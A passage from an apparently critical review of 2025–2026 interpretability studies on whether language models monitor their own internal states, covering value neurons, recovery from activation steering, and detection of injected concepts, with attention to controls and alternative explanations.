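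Xu and colleagues also raise the concern that the value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. Zeroing such a coordinate changes the residual stream a lot, and rescaling then magnifies the remaining coordinates, as it does in self-repair. In layer 2, they zeroed coordinates picked out by four methods related to extreme activations. The largest loss on MATH500 was 9.4 points, far below the 38.2 points lost when the value neurons were zeroed, so extreme activations seem unlikely to explain the effect in that layer. They ran no such controls in layers 3 to 5. In layer 3, zeroing the coordinates selected by Wanda, a method that does not use reward, lowered the score by 27 points.

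It is also unclear how stable the selection is. The top 1% of coordinates in the original Qwen-2.5-7B and in the version trained with reinforcement learning overlapped by roughly 44%, compared with the 1% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the probe does not pick coordinates arbitrarily. But Xu and colleagues did not compare probes trained on different sets of responses from the same model, and they list this as a remaining problem. They call their interventions preliminary, but their conclusion says the interventions "confirm" a specific tie to reward.

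### Dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues also report "dopamine neurons", named after brain cells that respond when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. They split each solution into paragraphs and had the model complete the solution several times from the end of each paragraph. If 2 of 10 completions succeed before a paragraph and 8 of 10 succeed after it, the paragraph has raised the value by about 0.6. They trained a second probe to predict these changes, and it too worked about as well with a small share of the coordinates as with all of them.

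The predictions were weak. Across the layers of the 7-billion-weight model, their average rank correlation with the actual changes was 0.28, even though the researchers left out paragraphs that changed the value by 0.3 or less. Still, using the probe to choose each next paragraph from four candidates gave three models an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500, compared with 66.1% for a random choice. But the researchers used the signal to select text, so this result doesn't show whether the model itself uses it.

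To link the value neurons to the dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in the early layers of a 14-billion-weight model and recorded one dopamine neuron. The peaks and troughs in its activation moved, whereas zeroing a random 20% of neurons changed little. They see this as a sign of one coherent subsystem. But zeroing 1% of value neurons in a single layer was enough to ruin a smaller model's ability to do mathematics, so zeroing twenty times that share would probably disturb most later signals, whatever they represent.

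### Recovery from steering

A monitor might instead detect that a reply is going wrong while the model is writing it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, looked for such a monitor by steering models off topic. They asked the models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, and added an unrelated direction to the residual stream at every token of the reply. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations down into many features called latents, only a few of which are active at a time.

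In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered with a latent for positions of the human body. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. Another language model split the replies at explicit restarts like this and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered replies, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8% of all steered replies. Each of four smaller models improved its score this way in less than 1% of its steered replies. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 replies.

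McKenzie and colleagues then looked for latents that behave differently when a question is paired with its own answer than when it is paired with another question's answer. They found 26 in Llama-3.3-70B and held them at zero during steering.

| Condition | Replies with a restart | Replies with a restart that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, 26 selected latents at zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
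| Steering, 26 random latents at zero | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The random latents were active about as often and as strongly as the selected ones, so the effect is specific to the selected latents. It is also limited, since three quarters of the restarts remained. Of the 26 selected latents, eighteen were more active with a mismatched answer, as a detector of off-topic text should be, and eight were less active. On 20 new questions, zeroing either group alone seemed to reduce successful restarts more than zeroing all 26, but each condition had only about 7 to 12 successful restarts, too few to interpret. McKenzie and colleagues say they have not isolated a monitoring circuit.

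Another experiment shows that a restart does not require a monitor of internal states. The researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic replies and had the unsteered model continue them as its own. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Under steering, the comparable rate was 2 to 3%, and about half of the restarts helped.

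The steered rate is low partly because the comparison leaves out questions on which the model had corrected itself early. Compared with the 7.4% from the main experiment, the unsteered model's restart rate ranged from about the same to nearly double. The unsteered model had no internal disturbance to detect, so the off-topic words were enough to trigger a restart.

The model must still do some kind of answer checking, because it has to respond to a mismatch between the question and the text so far. The 26 latents could be part of that check. Zeroing them in the unsteered model, with the same off-topic openings, would show whether they contribute to the check or only to the model's reaction to steering.

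### What happens after the restart

Steering continues after a restart, so something has to keep the reply on topic. The new, relevant text could do this by itself, because a language model tends to stay on the topic of the preceding text. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 replies in which Llama-3.3-70B had recovered. They replaced the recovery with relevant text of the same length from an unsteered run and let the steered model continue.

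| What precedes the scored text, under steering | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| Relevant text from an unsteered run | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

Relevant text thus accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest several explanations for the rest. The model's own correction may be a stronger cue than ordinary relevant text, restarting may activate other mechanisms, or the model may use the disturbance itself as information about what to suppress. Only the last explanation would require a monitor of internal states.

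Selection may also explain some of the gap. A reply counted as a recovery only if its last attempt scored higher than its first, so the 54.5 comes only from runs that had improved. The runs with inserted text were not selected this way. To remove this advantage, the researchers could cut off each recovery just after the restart phrase, generate several new continuations under steering, and score all of them.

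When McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed the same. A prompt with an instruction to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. They don't take this increase as evidence of an existing monitor, because the instruction may just make restart phrases more likely.

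### Reports of injected concepts

In 2025, Jack Lindsey injected a concept such as "bread" into models by adding its direction to the residual stream, then asked whether they detected an injected thought and what it was about. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate at which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and also named the concept as about 20%, with almost no false alarms.

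Naming an injected concept is less surprising than detecting the injection. A model with a "bread" direction added to its residual stream is likely to write about bread whether or not it has a monitor. To report an injection, the model has to distinguish a disturbed state from a normal one. Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, therefore focused on detection. They worked mainly with Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers, and injected 500 concepts at layer 37. At their usual injection strength, the model reported about 39% of the injections and gave no false alarms.

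Macar and colleagues describe a circuit with two stages. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of features, which they call evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger. These suppress certain MLP features in later layers, called gates. The gates raise the logit of "No" relative to "Yes" and are most active when there is no injection. When they are weak enough, the model answers "Yes" instead of its default "No".

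To test this, they changed the 200 strongest gates. They also measured how often the model named the concept when its reply already began by confirming an injected thought.

| Condition | Reports an injection | Names the concept after a given "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | 39.5% | 57.7% |
| Injection, gates reset to their normal values | 10.1% | 46.2% |
| No injection, gates set to their values under injection | Up to 25.1% | Not tested |

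The first drop is partly a result of how the researchers chose the gates. They picked features that directly push the answer towards "No", and restoring such features should produce more "No" answers in almost any circuit. The evidence about what controls the gates is more informative. The top gate's activity roughly doubled when Macar and colleagues reset its evidence carriers. The gate also weakened when they injected a concept's direction with the opposite sign, so it does not simply follow one direction that means "yes". But no small group of carriers had much effect on detection, so the system is diffuse rather than a compact module.

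The gate's response to injection was much weaker in the model before chat training. At that stage, its outputs reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, false alarms disappeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The apparent self-monitoring thus depends on a learned default of answering "No", which a disturbance can interrupt.

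### Detection or a weaker "No"

A circuit that interrupts a default "No" might do so for questions unrelated to the model's own state. Lederman and Mahowald tested this in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) while repeating Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Among coherent replies, the rate of detecting an injection peaked at 53.9% in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama. Neither model reported an injection in a few dozen trials without one.

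Models showed little bias towards "yes" on questions whose answer was obviously "no", but a good deal on questions that more closely matched the one about their own injection. Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen and asked it whether *another* model had received an injection. At many injection layers, Qwen answered "yes" as often as it did about itself. At those layers, the injection seems to make "no" a less likely answer to a whole family of questions, so Qwen's answer about itself is no evidence of a monitor.

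Lederman and Mahowald base their case on the layers where the model said yes more often to the question about itself than to the control questions. Even in those layers, the model sometimes said yes to the controls. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the detection rates in the same layers. The difference may reflect a real sensitivity to injection, or the wording of the main question may make it easier to answer "yes".

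### Detecting an injection and naming it

Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection is content-agnostic: the model can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify what it is. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If detection gave access to the concept, one would expect wrong guesses to be close in meaning to the right answer, such as "cake" for "bread".

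The timing of the model's guesses fits this account. In Qwen, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, the model reported injections about as often but named the right concept much less often in the later layers. The model therefore seems to name the concept correctly largely because the injection pushes it towards that concept as it writes.

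In a further experiment, the concept word appeared in the conversation before the question. For Llama with injection at layer 40, this raised detection from 28.7% to 36.5% and correct naming from 8.1% to 17.4%. Lederman and Mahowald take the larger effect on naming as evidence that detection and naming use separate mechanisms, but the test is weak because a model that can read the word can also repeat it.

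Resetting the gates in Gemma3-27B harmed detection much more than naming, while ending the injection early harmed naming much more than detection. Together these results look like a double dissociation, but they come from different models. And if naming is mostly a direct effect of the injection, the contrast is between a possible monitor and ordinary steering, not between two parts of a monitor.

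A detector can also depend on which concept was injected even when the model's report doesn't name the concept. Gemma3-27B reported 97% of injections of "trees" and none of "monuments". Some of its evidence carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is "granite". The detector may therefore consist of many narrow responses that all feed into one "No", which would lose the information about the concept before the model answers.

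Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs of a closer link in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They tested 24 variations of the prompt, measuring how well the model detected injected concepts and how well its activations could be used to identify which of nine concepts had been injected. Prompts that improved one measure tended to improve the other (r = 0.68). A shared mechanism would explain this, but so would two separate mechanisms that could both improve when a prompt makes the model use more of the earlier conversation. The correlation was not significant in two larger models.

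### An internal "yes" and a printed "no"

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also report a conflict between an internal reading and the output. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, and removed it before asking about the injection. The wording of that first part was fixed, so the model could not infer the injection from odd replies of its own. It could only use what remained in the stored states of the earlier tokens.

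With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, so the model almost always denied the injection. But the logit lens showed a strong "yes" signal around layer 60 of 64, which the last two or three layers reduced. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised the final probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%.

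The model may have a single yes-or-no score with a strict cutoff, like network A, although this looks like a separate judge that the output does not follow. The logit lens reads the same score earlier, and a later bias towards "No" would reduce it, much as the gates do in Gemma3-27B. A rise from 0.2% to 0.3% could still separate injected from normal runs perfectly if it occurred every time. Comparing the AUC of the final score with that of the score at layer 60 would show whether the last layers destroy the information or only shift it.

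The wording of the question also matters in ways one would not expect from a precise monitor. Accuracy was highest, at 84%, when the prompt contained meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient. Falsely telling the model that someone had changed its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. The injection also raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on general questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, the increase on these questions was larger than on the question about injection.

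All these experiments rely on disturbances that never occur in normal use, so the circuit may not monitor anything outside the laboratory. A researcher could test this by recording the gates and evidence carriers in Gemma3-27B during ordinary conversations and checking whether they change before the model makes or corrects a mistake. If they do, resetting them to their usual values should make the model correct itself less often without changing its answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions.
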